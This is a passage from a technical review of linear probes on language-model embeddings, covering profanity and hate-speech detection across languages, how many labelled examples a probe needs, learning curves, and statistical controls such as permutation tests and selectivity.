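
The scores in the table are also somewhat too high, because each is the best result on the test tweets across ten training-set sizes. This selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain from projection in German (14.2 points, or about 32 of 222 tweets) and English (20.6 points, or about 38 of 186). Projection did help in both languages, but not necessarily because it isolated profanity.

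### Why the projection helped

Any linear probe on the projected vectors is equivalent to a linear probe on the plain BERT vectors with a particular set of 768 weights. The plain vectors therefore contained everything the projected probe used, but LDA did not find those weights without the projection. Hahn and colleagues conclude instead that the plain vectors could not transfer from the training pairs to the test tweets.

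Projection probably helps because the within-class covariance S is hard to estimate from so few sentences. LDA on the plain vectors had 20 to 200 sentences for 768 coordinates, so S was singular at every training size. Projecting onto few enough components can make it invertible. Hahn and colleagues say they used LDA in all their experiments but do not mention a solver, ridge or shrinkage, so it is unclear how their software handled the singular matrix. None of their experiments directly tests whether poor estimation of S explains the gain.

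Minimal pairs make this estimation problem worse. Let the two halves of pair i have the vectors t_i + g_i and t_i − g_i, where t_i is the midpoint and g_i is half the difference. Their deviations from the class means are the deviation of t_i from the average midpoint, plus or minus the deviation of g_i from the average half-difference. When the two classes are pooled, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

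S = C_t + C_g

Here C_t is the covariance of the midpoints and C_g is that of the half-differences. Swapping one word usually changes the mean of a tweet's token vectors only a little, so C_g should be much smaller than C_t. LDA therefore gives the most weight to directions where only C_g contributes. These directions reflect how one swap differs from another, for example how replacing an insult differs from replacing "verkacken". A few dozen pairs are too few to estimate these directions well, and PCA without centring would discard many of them.

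The effect of centring supports this explanation. Centring removes the topic before PCA, so it should have helped more if projection had worked by isolating profanity. With the German model, it instead gave lower scores on profanity at almost every training size and did no better than the plain vectors on hate. The multilingual results also fit, since the plain vectors fell behind as the number of pairs grew. This resembles the rise in error that Krijthe and Loog found when extra examples add badly estimated directions.

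Estimation may explain only part of the gain, because with the German model the plain vectors nearly caught up on profanity at 70 to 80 pairs, even though S was still far from full rank. Hahn and colleagues did not fit shrinkage LDA or a difference-in-means probe to all 768 coordinates, which would have been a good test.

Later results support the view that plain BERT vectors contain the information. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) trained L2-penalized logistic regression on averaged BERT vectors, including vectors for toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments. They also measured how well clusters of the vectors matched the labels at many levels of detail. On this clustering measure, plain BERT vectors scored 96.8 for toxicity, compared with about 80 on two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a question about toxicity to the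 input left the score almost unchanged, at 96.7. The score correlated strongly with probe performance across their experiments, though it is not a probe's accuracy.

### Profanity or particular words

The profane and neutral tweets in each training pair differ only in the swear words and their replacements. A probe could therefore separate them by recognising certain German words, many of which probably also appear in the German test tweets. Hahn and colleagues did not test the probe separately on tweets whose swear words were missing from the training pairs, or compare it with a simple word count.

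The transfer to English is evidence against pure memorisation of German words, but German tweets also contain English swear words, and "bitch" was one of the words in the German word tests. Arabic would be a cleaner test because it uses a different script. The 24 profane and neutral Arabic tweets are too few to settle the question, but the 100 tweets in the Arabic hate set give an interval of about 56–75%, so there was probably some real transfer.

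The errors suggest that the probe also reacted to negative words such as "crime" and to words about religion, race and politics. Most errors were tweets labelled neutral that the probe flagged, often because of such words. One example is "No Good Friday agreement, no deals with Trump." Some of the labels were themselves doubtful, including that of a French tweet that calls someone a whore but was labelled neutral. Many of the false alarms may have occurred because the training data included no ordinary tweets about the news. Every neutral example was a tweet that had originally contained a swear word.

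Individual words account for much of what probes detect in toxic text in general. GloVe, like FastText, gives each word a fixed vector. In *MTEB* (2022), a benchmark for text embeddings, averaged GloVe vectors scored 65.4% on a dataset of toxic comments, compared with 70.0% for BERT.

A stricter test uses negatives worded like the positives. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, ran such a test on harmful requests rather than profanity. They trained logistic regression on vectors of 450 English prompts from two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and tested it on machine translations into nine languages. When the harmless examples were ordinary instructions, AUROC on the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was at least 0.977 in every language. When the harmless examples were worded like harmful requests, AUROC was still 0.993 in French and 0.961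 in Arabic but fell to 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic.

Bad translation does not seem to be the main cause of these drops. When Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English, the Telugu ones matched the originals about as well as the Arabic ones did. The tokenizer splits Telugu and Amharic words into many more pieces, which may weaken the signal at the last token, but it does the same to Hindi, where AUROC was 0.931. With only nine languages, the cause remains unclear. The results make transfer from German to French or Arabic more plausible than it was in 2021, but they show that easy negatives can make transfer look much better than it is.

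*Qwen-Scope* (2026) also points to partly shared representations. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features associated with toxic text were the same across languages, especially in the middle layers, and related languages shared more of them. Features found in English could detect toxicity in other languages.

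### Toxicity and implicit hate with newer embeddings

Linear classifiers on newer embeddings can transfer fairly well between kinds of text in the same language. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025), a linear support vector machine trained on a large collection of online comments reached an AUROC of 0.900 and an F1 of 0.741 on chat messages from the game Dota 2, with no training on game chat. *Structuring Semantic Embeddings for Principle Evaluation* (2026) reports a weighted F1 of 0.925 for toxic comments with frozen vectors from a 2024 embedding model. However, an adapter, a small network trained on the labels, transformed those vectors before they were classified, so the result does not show how well a linear probe would work on the original vectors.

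Implicit hate is harder to detect because it may contain no telltale word. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) still describes it as a significant challenge, while keyword matching easily catches explicit hate.

In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) tested four recent embedding models on this task. The largest, NV-Embed, has seven billion parameters. They trained classifiers on about 11,000 tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, which draws on accounts of US extremist groups, and left out the explicitly hateful tweets. They tested on other tweets from this corpus and on three more datasets: SBIC, which contains social media posts with implied stereotypes; DynaHate, which contains examples people wrote to fool a classifier; and ToxiGen, which contains machine-generated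 statements about minorities. The table gives macro F1.

| Test set | Best earlier BERT-type model | Frozen NV-Embed | Fine-tuned NV-Embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 80.6 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| SBIC | 67.9 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| DynaHate | 63.1 | 65.6 | 72.6 |
| ToxiGen | 64.5 | 76.6 | 84.8 |

On tweets like the training data, a classifier trained on frozen vectors did almost as well as fine-tuning the whole model. On the other datasets, it scored 4 to 8 points below fine-tuning but above the older models. Its lead over the older models on DynaHate is uncertain because its score there varied by about 3 points between runs.

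Cheremetiev and colleagues call the frozen version "linear probing", but their classifier was a small two-layer neural network, so their results don't show that implicit hate is linearly decodable. They also used more than fifty times as much training data as Hahn and colleagues.

NV-Embed had also already been trained on toxicity labels. *NV-Embed* (2024) lists ToxicConversations, a dataset of comments labelled toxic or not, among the model's training data. Training moved each comment's vector closer to that of the correct label text and away from that of the wrong one. Other embedding models are trained on the same labels, including the one described in the *LGAI-EMBEDDING-Preview Technical Report* (2025). Cheremetiev and colleagues found no sign that the embedding models they tested had been trained on the four hate datasets, but a good score with NV-Embed still cannot show that the concept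 emerges from general language training. The BERT models of 2021 are a better test of this because Hahn and colleagues adapted them without labels.

Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, used a linear classifier. They averaged the vectors of each class, usually over 500 examples, and gave each new text the label of the class whose mean had the higher cosine similarity to its vector. If all vectors have length 1, this is a difference-in-means probe without a constant. However, their models had already been fine-tuned on hate speech or safety data.

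The method helped most when a model was applied to a new dataset. A BERT model fine-tuned on explicit hate had a macro F1 of 43.4 on SBIC with its original output layer and 71.4 with class means computed from SBIC examples. On the dataset used for fine-tuning, the two approaches scored about the same. As with the French tweets, a low score on new data can come from the final classifier even when the vectors still separate the classes.

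Class means detected implicit hate less well when the model had not been fine-tuned for it. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, they reached a macro F1 of 73.8 with a BERT model fine-tuned on that corpus, but only 57.2 and 61.5 with models fine-tuned on the two explicit datasets. With Llama Guard, which was trained to detect unsafe content in general, they reached 62.3.

Proskurina and colleagues also conclude that recognising implicit hate takes more layers than recognising explicit hate. They let the classifier stop at the first layer where one class mean was clearly closer than the other. With BERT, it stopped on average at layer 10.5 for both implicit datasets, 9.8 for one explicit dataset and 10.7 for the other. With OPT, a small decoder, the earliest average stop was on an implicit dataset. On these averages, the difference in depth is small and inconsistent.

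The newer classifiers still make some of the mistakes that Hahn and colleagues found in 2021. Cheremetiev and colleagues report that their NV-Embed classifier tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful. It gave "They are stupid" a hate probability of 0.41, but 0.53 when the sentence was about white people, 0.65 for Black people and 0.69 for Jews. Some increase from 0.41 may be correct, since hate speech by definition targets a group, but the probability also varied with the group named.

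## How many labelled examples a probe needs

Ten labelled sentences per class can be enough to show that a concept is linearly decodable, but it may take nearly a thousand to pin down the direction of the probe's weights. How many are enough depends on which of four measurable criteria the probe has to meet:

- Held-out accuracy is near its plateau. A workable rule is that doubling the training set would add less than one percentage point.

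- Probes trained on different random samples of the same size have nearly the same accuracy.

- Those probes also have similar weight directions, with a cosine similarity of, say, at least 0.9.

- The confidence interval for the accuracy excludes the baseline, which is usually the score from guessing or from always choosing the more common class.

The number of labelled examples a probe needs depends on its use. To claim only that profanity is decodable, a researcher needs enough examples for the confidence interval around the probe's score to exclude the baseline. A probe used as a detector should also have enough that adding more would barely improve its score. When people interpret the probe's weights or add them to a model's vectors, it matters that the direction of the weights stays about the same when the probe is trained on different examples.

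### The expected accuracy of a difference-in-means probe

Suppose each class has a spherical Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, and the class means are a distance D apart. If a difference-in-means probe is trained on n sentences per class, each coordinate of an estimated class mean has a random error with variance 1/n. Each of the probe's weights is the difference between two such estimates, so its error has variance 2/n.

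The true mean difference has a squared length of D², and the errors in the d coordinates add about 2d/n. The weight vector therefore has a length of about √(D² + 2d/n), which is also the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The errors don't change the gap between the two average scores much, because they point in random directions. That gap is about D², so each average lies D²/2 from the boundary. Dividing this distance by the standard deviation gives

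accuracy ≈ Φ((D²/2) / √(D² + 2d/n))

with Φ defined as before. The formula ignores the error in the threshold, which costs about half a point at n = 10 and less for larger samples. As n grows, the accuracy approaches Φ(D/2).

The same reasoning gives the cosine similarity between two probes trained on separate samples, which is about D²/(D² + 2d/n). For D = 4 and d = 768, the results are:

| Sentences per class | Expected accuracy | Standard deviation between training sets | Cosine similarity of two probes |
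|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 2 points | 0.09 |
| 50 | 88% | 0.9 points | 0.34 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.4 points | 0.51 |
| 200 | 95% | 0.2 points | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 97% | under 0.1 points | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 98% | 0 | 1 |

The criteria are met at very different sample sizes. With ten sentences per class, an accuracy of 73% is clearly above chance on a test set of 100. The spread between training sets falls below one point at about 50 sentences per class. Accuracy reaches its plateau, by the one-point rule, at about 300 per class. The similarity between directions doesn't reach 0.9 until almost 900 per class.

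Two probes trained on ten sentences per class are nearly perpendicular, although both are 73% accurate. Each contains a small part of the true direction and a lot of noise, which differs between the two probes. Even at 100 sentences per class, where both are 92% accurate, their scores for sentences of the same class correlate at only about 0.5.

### Dominant directions

Language models' vectors are not spherical. With a within-class covariance matrix S and a mean difference Δ = m₁ − m₀, the formula becomes

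accuracy ≈ Φ((Δ·Δ/2) / √(ΔᵀSΔ + (2/n) tr S²))

Here tr S² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of S, which are variances. They are squared because a large variance along a direction adds error in two ways. It makes the estimated weight for that direction noisier, and it increases the spread of the sentence coordinates that this noisy weight multiplies.

Suppose ten of the 768 directions have a variance of 25 instead of 1, and the concept lies outside them. This raises tr S² from 768 to 7,008, so the probe needs about nine times as many examples for the same accuracy. With 100 sentences per class, the formula gives 74%, about the same as with ten per class when every variance was 1. The standard deviation of accuracy between training sets rises from 0.4 points to roughly 4. Shrinkage LDA can reduce the weight on high-variance directions, as it probably did with E5-Mistral's vectors.

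But dominant directions make the task easier if they contain the concept. Suppose 20 directions have variance 1, the other 748 have variance 0.01, and the mean difference lies within the 20. Then tr S² is about 20, and ten sentences per class give 96%. The number of coordinates alone is therefore a poor guide to the number of examples needed.

### Minimal pairs and extra negatives

Minimal pairs can save a lot of labelling, because whatever the two halves share, such as the topic, cancels out of the mean difference. In the spherical example, if what the halves share varies ten times as much as half their difference, ten pairs give an accuracy of 89%, compared with 73% for ten unrelated sentences per class. The LDA probes that Hahn and colleagues trained on 10 to 100 pairs could not fully benefit from this because training them also required estimating S.

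Positive examples are often scarce while negatives are plentiful. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the noise term 2d/n becomes d/n₁ + d/n₀. Compared with a balanced training set, unlimited negatives halve this term, which improves the probe's direction as much as doubling both classes would. In the spherical example, they raise AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 with ten positives, but only from 0.98 to 0.99 with 100.

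Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, also found that extra negatives helped mainly when positives were scarce. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positives and negatives or all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and lowered it by 0.011 with 50 to 150.

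Unequal sample sizes also shift the threshold. Estimating a class mean from n examples adds d/n, on average, to the squared distance between that mean and a new sentence. With ten profane sentences and thousands of neutral ones, this adds 77 to the squared distance from the profane mean and almost nothing to the squared distance from the neutral one. The true squared distance between the class means is only 16, so a nearest-centroid probe would label almost every sentence neutral, despite its better AUROC. The threshold has to be set separately in such cases.

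Positive examples can also be generated. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a small GPT-4o model write new spam based on 1 to 10 real emails. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 gave worse results, probably because the probes learned the generator's style.

### Measured learning curves

The most useful measurements for sentence probes come from Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper. They used 17 tasks with two to four classes each. For each text, they wrote a prompt containing the text and a question about its class. They gave the prompt to the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (2023) and took the final vector. They then trained L2-penalised logistic regression on the vector's 4,096 coordinates and averaged the results over 50 random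 train-test splits. The table shows percentage accuracy by the total number of training examples across all classes.

| Task | 10 | 30 | 100 | 250 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 86 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Movie reviews | 85 | 89 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Irony in tweets | 70 | 78 | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Spam | 69 | 81 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| Hate in tweets | 59 | 63 | 68 | 71 | 72 |
| Offensive tweets | 58 | 64 | 67 | 70 | 72 |
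| Mean of 17 tasks | 69 | 75 | 80 | 82 | 83 |

GPT-4, a leading model at the time of the tests, averaged 77% without any examples. On most tasks, the probe scored higher than GPT-4 with 60 to 75 examples per class or fewer. Detecting offensive tweets and detecting hateful tweets, the tasks closest to detecting profanity, were among the slowest to learn, and the probe was still improving slightly on them at 400 examples.

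The spherical formula greatly underestimates accuracy here. Accuracy on movie reviews levels off at about 91%, which corresponds to D = 2.7. With 4,096 equal directions and five reviews per class, the formula predicts 54%, but the measured accuracy was 85%. Setting the number of directions, d, to 12 reproduces the 85%, and the formula then predicts 89% for 30 examples and 90% for 100, matching the measurements. These results would be expected if only about a dozen directions mattered. For spam, the same calculation gives about 170 directions, and its predictions for larger samples are about 3 percentage points too low. The comparison is rough because penalised logistic regression can correct for unequal variances, unlike a difference-in-means probe.

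Buckmann and Hill also found direct evidence that few directions matter. The first ten principal components held 58% to 79% of the variance in the vectors. With small training sets, a probe on a few components did as well as one on all 4,096 coordinates. When they rescaled the components to equal variance, accuracy fell sooner as they added components, because the probe gave weight to directions that separated the training examples by chance. Such directions are common in small samples. With five examples per class, about 33 of 4,096 irrelevant coordinates would separate the classes perfectly.

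The question in the prompt seems to move the concept into the dominant directions. Without the question, the median share of the variance in the first ten components fell from 63% to 39%. In the two tasks tested with different prompt wordings, prompts with little or no instruction lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points when there were few training examples. With 100 examples, probes on vectors from BGE-large averaged 73%, compared with 80% for Llama 2. On irony, they reached 59%, compared with 82% for Llama 2.

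Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found the same benefit with a version of GPT-4o. They trained probes for harassment, violence, factual errors and sentiment. Adding a yes-or-no question after the passage and probing the last token was broadly the most data-efficient method, and its advantage over the same probe without the question was largest when there were few labels. However, the model has to process the passage again with the question attached.

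Tillman and Mossing also had some success with features from sparse autoencoders, taking each feature's largest value over all tokens. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test using only the last token. They trained probes on 113 datasets at 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples. At each size, they selected the method with the best validation score, once from five ordinary methods and once from those five plus probes on autoencoder features. On average, adding the autoencoder features didn't improve the test results at any size. The two papers' results may differ because they handled tokens differently. Tillman and Mossing found that taking the maximum over tokens was crucial for these features.

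With the smallest training sets, most of the methods Kantamneni and colleagues tried had perfect validation scores, so they could not tell from validation which was best. With 4 to 12 examples, they held out two at a time for validation. If one is positive and the other negative, the AUROC on that pair can only be 0, 1 or, for a tie, 0.5. With so few labels, it is better to choose the method and penalty beforehand.

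Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama 3 8B to detect toxicity, using about 24,000 online comments. Accuracy reached about 90% in the middle layers. Reducing the training set to as few as 250 comments caused no severe loss of accuracy on the same 6,000 validation comments. With that many validation comments, the 95% interval around 90% extends less than one point on each side, so chance has little effect on the measured accuracy. However, the labels came from another toxicity classifier, which may be easier to imitate than human judgements.

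Cheng and Amo Alonso nevertheless used all 24,000 comments to train the probes that steered the model's output. This was sensible because steering moves the model's vectors along the probe's weights. It therefore needs a stable direction, and finding one takes more examples than reaching good accuracy.

### Which kinds of text the examples cover

The number of examples a probe needs also depends on how many different things count as the concept. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the test conversations came from 14 other collections. The probes scored every token linearly and took a weighted average of the scores. The table gives the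 mean AUROC on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, with training conversations written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Concept | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

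The instruction probe needs far more data than the probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, although each part of its task is almost as easy to learn as theirs. The test data contain six ways of failing to follow an instruction, such as refusing for no good reason or contradicting a supplied document. When Checkervarty trained and tested on one kind of conversation at a time, probes for all three concepts typically made half of their total gain with 7 to 11 generated examples. But when a probe trained on one kind was tested on the other kinds, its AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. With real conversations, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

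For profanity, the kinds might be insults, expletives, sexual vocabulary and disguised spellings. If a probe trained on insults also detects expletives, a few dozen examples may be enough for both. Otherwise, each kind needs its own examples. Adding examples of the wrong kind can make a probe less accurate. When one generator received only a general description of the instruction concept, the AUROC of the probe trained on its examples fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

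These counts exclude a separate set of 290 to 1,908 real labelled conversations, depending on the concept, that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training each probe. Someone with only 80 labelled examples in total would probably get worse results.

Label errors can also make a curve level off. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), probes for human preferences between chatbot answers reached only 60–62% on one dataset. The paper attributes this limit to the annotators, who agree with each other about 63% of the time. But a probe can score higher than the annotators' agreement rate. If annotators err independently and equally often, 63% agreement means that each is right about three quarters of the time, and a perfect probe would match their labels equally often. Label noise may therefore explain much of the low score, but probably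 not all of it.

### Uncertainty from the test set

A larger training set improves the probe, but measuring its accuracy more precisely requires a larger test set. If the test sentences are independent, the number that the probe labels correctly follows a binomial distribution. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for accuracy from Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples.

| Test sentences | Interval if 75% are correct | Interval if about 92% are correct | Correct labels needed to exclude 50% |
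|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 55–88% | 74–98% | 17 |
| 100 | 66–82% | 85–96% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 72–78% | 90–94% | 531 |

With 24 sentences, as in the Arabic profanity test, a researcher can detect a strong concept but can't tell a mediocre probe from a good one. The confidence intervals are too narrow if many test sentences are near-copies, because near-copies add little information.

Cross-validation uses every labelled sentence for both training and testing, but the accuracy estimate is still imprecise when there are few sentences. With 40 sentences and a true accuracy of 80%, the binomial standard deviation is 6.3 points, so a 95% interval extends about 12 points on each side. The variation between folds is not a reliable measure of this uncertainty, because the folds share most of their training data.

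Choosing the best of several cross-validated results biases the accuracy estimate upward. If ten settings all had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best would score almost 90% on average. Real settings share many errors, so the bias is smaller, but it can easily exceed the differences in accuracy between settings.

Buckmann and Hill measured the noise by drawing 250 random samples at each size and cross-validating the probe on each. They compared the result with GPT-4's accuracy on the same examples. At the smallest size, GPT-4 was generally better on average, but its lead was not large enough in any of the 17 tasks to show up reliably in a single sample. With up to 400 examples, the probe ended up reliably ahead in seven tasks, while GPT-4 was reliably ahead at some size in only three. The few dozen labels people might collect to check a prompted model are often enough to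 train a competitive probe.

### Drawing a learning curve and deciding when to stop

A learning curve shows whether more labels are likely to help. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Label the test set first, with at least 200 sentences from the kind of text the probe will be used on. At 80% accuracy, this gives an interval of about 5 or 6 points on each side. Keep both halves of a pair, and all near-copies, on the same side of the split.

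2. List the kinds of text that count as the concept and label some of each. Train on one kind and test on the others to see which kinds need their own examples.

3. Fix the layer, the way of combining tokens, the classifier and its penalty in advance. If that isn't possible, choose them using the training sentences only, and count any validation labels as part of the budget.

4. Train on 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 sentences per class, with at least ten random draws at each size, and test every probe on the same sentences. Draws that use more than half of the available sentences overlap heavily, so their spread will look too small.

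5. Plot the mean and standard deviation of accuracy and AUROC at each size. If AUROC has levelled off but accuracy is low, adjust the threshold before labelling more.

6. Compare the weights of probes trained on separate halves of the data. Their similarity shows how stable the direction is for half the sample, so it slightly understates the stability of the final probe. Draw both halves from the same mixture of texts, because directions can also differ between sources. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the directions between human and machine text were broadly but not perfectly aligned across collections, and that Reddit differed most.

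7. For a detector, stop after two doublings in a row that each add less than a point. A single flat step can be noise. In Checkervarty's curves, the gain from one size to the next had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01 in AUROC, even with eight draws per size. If the weights themselves matter, continue until the two halves give similar directions.

8. If the curve levels off too low, relabel a sample of the errors and look for missing kinds of text. Then try another layer or add a question to the prompt. More sentences of the same kind are unlikely to help.

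## Controls that show when a high score means nothing

With d coordinates and a constant, a linear probe can separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling, provided the points are in general position. Thomas Cover worked out this limit in 1965, and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation. In two dimensions, general position means that no three points lie on a line. A straight line can then produce all 8 labellings of three points, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. For the corners of a square, it can't produce the two labellings in which every corner differs from both its neighbours.

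The derivation adds points one at a time. Suppose a boundary separates the existing points. If it can also pass through the new point, nudging it puts that point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. If it can't, the new point has only one possible label. For p points, this gives

number of separable labellings = 2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, d)]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. There are 2^p labellings in all. With 768 coordinates, a probe can separate 769 sentences under every labelling, 1,400 sentences under 99.99% of labellings and 1,538 under exactly half. At 1,700 sentences, the share is below one in 10,000. Only with training sets of about that size does perfect training accuracy become evidence of a pattern in the labels.

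*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows how misleading training accuracy can be. Frank trained linear probes to separate 24 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, from 24 matched questions about other subjects. Training accuracy was 100% at every layer tested in all nine open models. In Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, it was also 100% for probes trained to separate food from technology, science from history, and geography from music. Those probes had only 16 prompts each, so their task was even easier. Shuffling the labels on the original 48 prompts gives a better comparison, and training accuracy was still 100% from layer 3 onwards.

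### Held-out folds and permutation tests

Testing a probe on held-out sentences can show whether its high score is meaningful. Frank split the 48 prompts into six folds, trained on five and tested on the sixth. Accuracy was about 50% with shuffled labels, compared with 73% to 100% across eight models with the real labels.

In a stricter version, Frank held out one of six political topics at a time and reported accuracies of 93.8% to 100%. Two of the topics had two test prompts each but counted as much in the average as Tiananmen, which had eight, so one error in either of the smaller topics would lower the average by 8 points. Frank concludes that the models encode a general concept of political sensitivity. But all six topics concern China, and holding out topics can't distinguish political sensitivity from anything else that the sensitive questions share.

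A permutation test turns the comparison with shuffled labels into a probability. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of layer or penalty, and records the held-out accuracy. After many shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 200 shuffles, as in Frank's test, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005. The shuffled runs use the same overlapping folds as the real run, so they include noise that binomial intervals leave out by assuming the test sentences are independent.

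With minimal pairs, the shuffle should only swap labels within pairs, because each pair has one profane sentence and one neutral one. Ten pairs allow 1,024 such labellings. Flipping every label in a labelling gives the same accuracy, so p can't fall below 2/1,024, or 1/512.

A small p-value doesn't imply a large effect. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained difference-in-means probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. They ran each experiment 100 times on different samples of sentences, with both real and shuffled training labels. They counted a probe as successful only if its advantage over the shuffled version was statistically significant and at least five percentage points.

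They chose that margin by testing probes where there was nothing to detect. "These dogs like to jump" and "these dogs likes to jump" first differ at the third word, and a decoder's vector for "dogs" can't depend on later words, so it is the same in both sentences. Probes on the token just before the difference scored between 2.6 points below and 1.7 points above the baseline. The margin is probably more informative than the significance test, because the 100 runs reuse many of the same sentences and are not independent.

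Shuffling all the labels breaks every link between vectors and labels, so a low p-value shows only that some link exists, which could be as simple as a difference in sentence length. Shuffling labels only within groups can rule out one such explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying a vector from a model's written reasoning into another run of the model will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position.

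Shuffling labels only among vectors from the same position preserves the link between position and label. The real probes still had an average AUROC 0.284 higher than the shuffled ones in a Llama model and 0.263 higher in a Qwen model. For profanity, shuffling labels among sentences of similar length would similarly test whether length explains the score.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their probes, trained on about 40,000 sentences, predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's vectors. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag and kept it the same in all sentences, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy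 on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it.

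In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to penalising probes for memorising, since people also learn a language partly by memorising words. They also argued that, in terms of information, there is no difference between a probe learning a task from the vectors and the vectors encoding it. They proposed changing the vectors instead of the labels, using a "control function" that replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word. Comparing the two shows how much information the context adds. By this measure, BERT gave more information about parts of speech than FastText in only 5 of 11 languages, and at most 9% more. In theory BERT's vectors can't contain less information, so results where they appeared to do so reflect the difficulty of training the probes.

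Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction by writing the probe's expected loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p‖q)

H(T) is the uncertainty in the labels, and I(T; R) is the information the vectors contain about them. KL(p‖q) measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The loss can be low because the vectors are informative or because the probe uses them well.

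Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent, and Belinkov repeats this in his review, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this good agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gave similarly low correlations.

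Their proof also assumes that the vectors contain no information about the random tags. But each tag depends only on the word, which the vector usually identifies. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the same assumption, after a probe that had looked highly selective in other tests scored 74% on random tags. Low selectivity is therefore best treated as a warning that memorised words could explain the score, not as proof that they do.

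Belinkov points out that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to whole sentences. Most sentences occur only once, so if each one gets a random label, the probe learns nothing that helps on the test set. Accuracy will be about 50%, and the control is just another permutation test. A useful control has to assign the random labels to something that recurs. For profanity, a researcher could assign each swear word to group A or B by coin flip and train the probe to sort new profane sentences into these groups. If the probe succeeds, it can recognise individual swear words and memorise a label for each, and it may be detecting profanity in the same way.

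*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a standard check and treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property. That conclusion is too strong for sentence probes, because a probe that detects only sentence length can also have high selectivity.

### Untrained encoders

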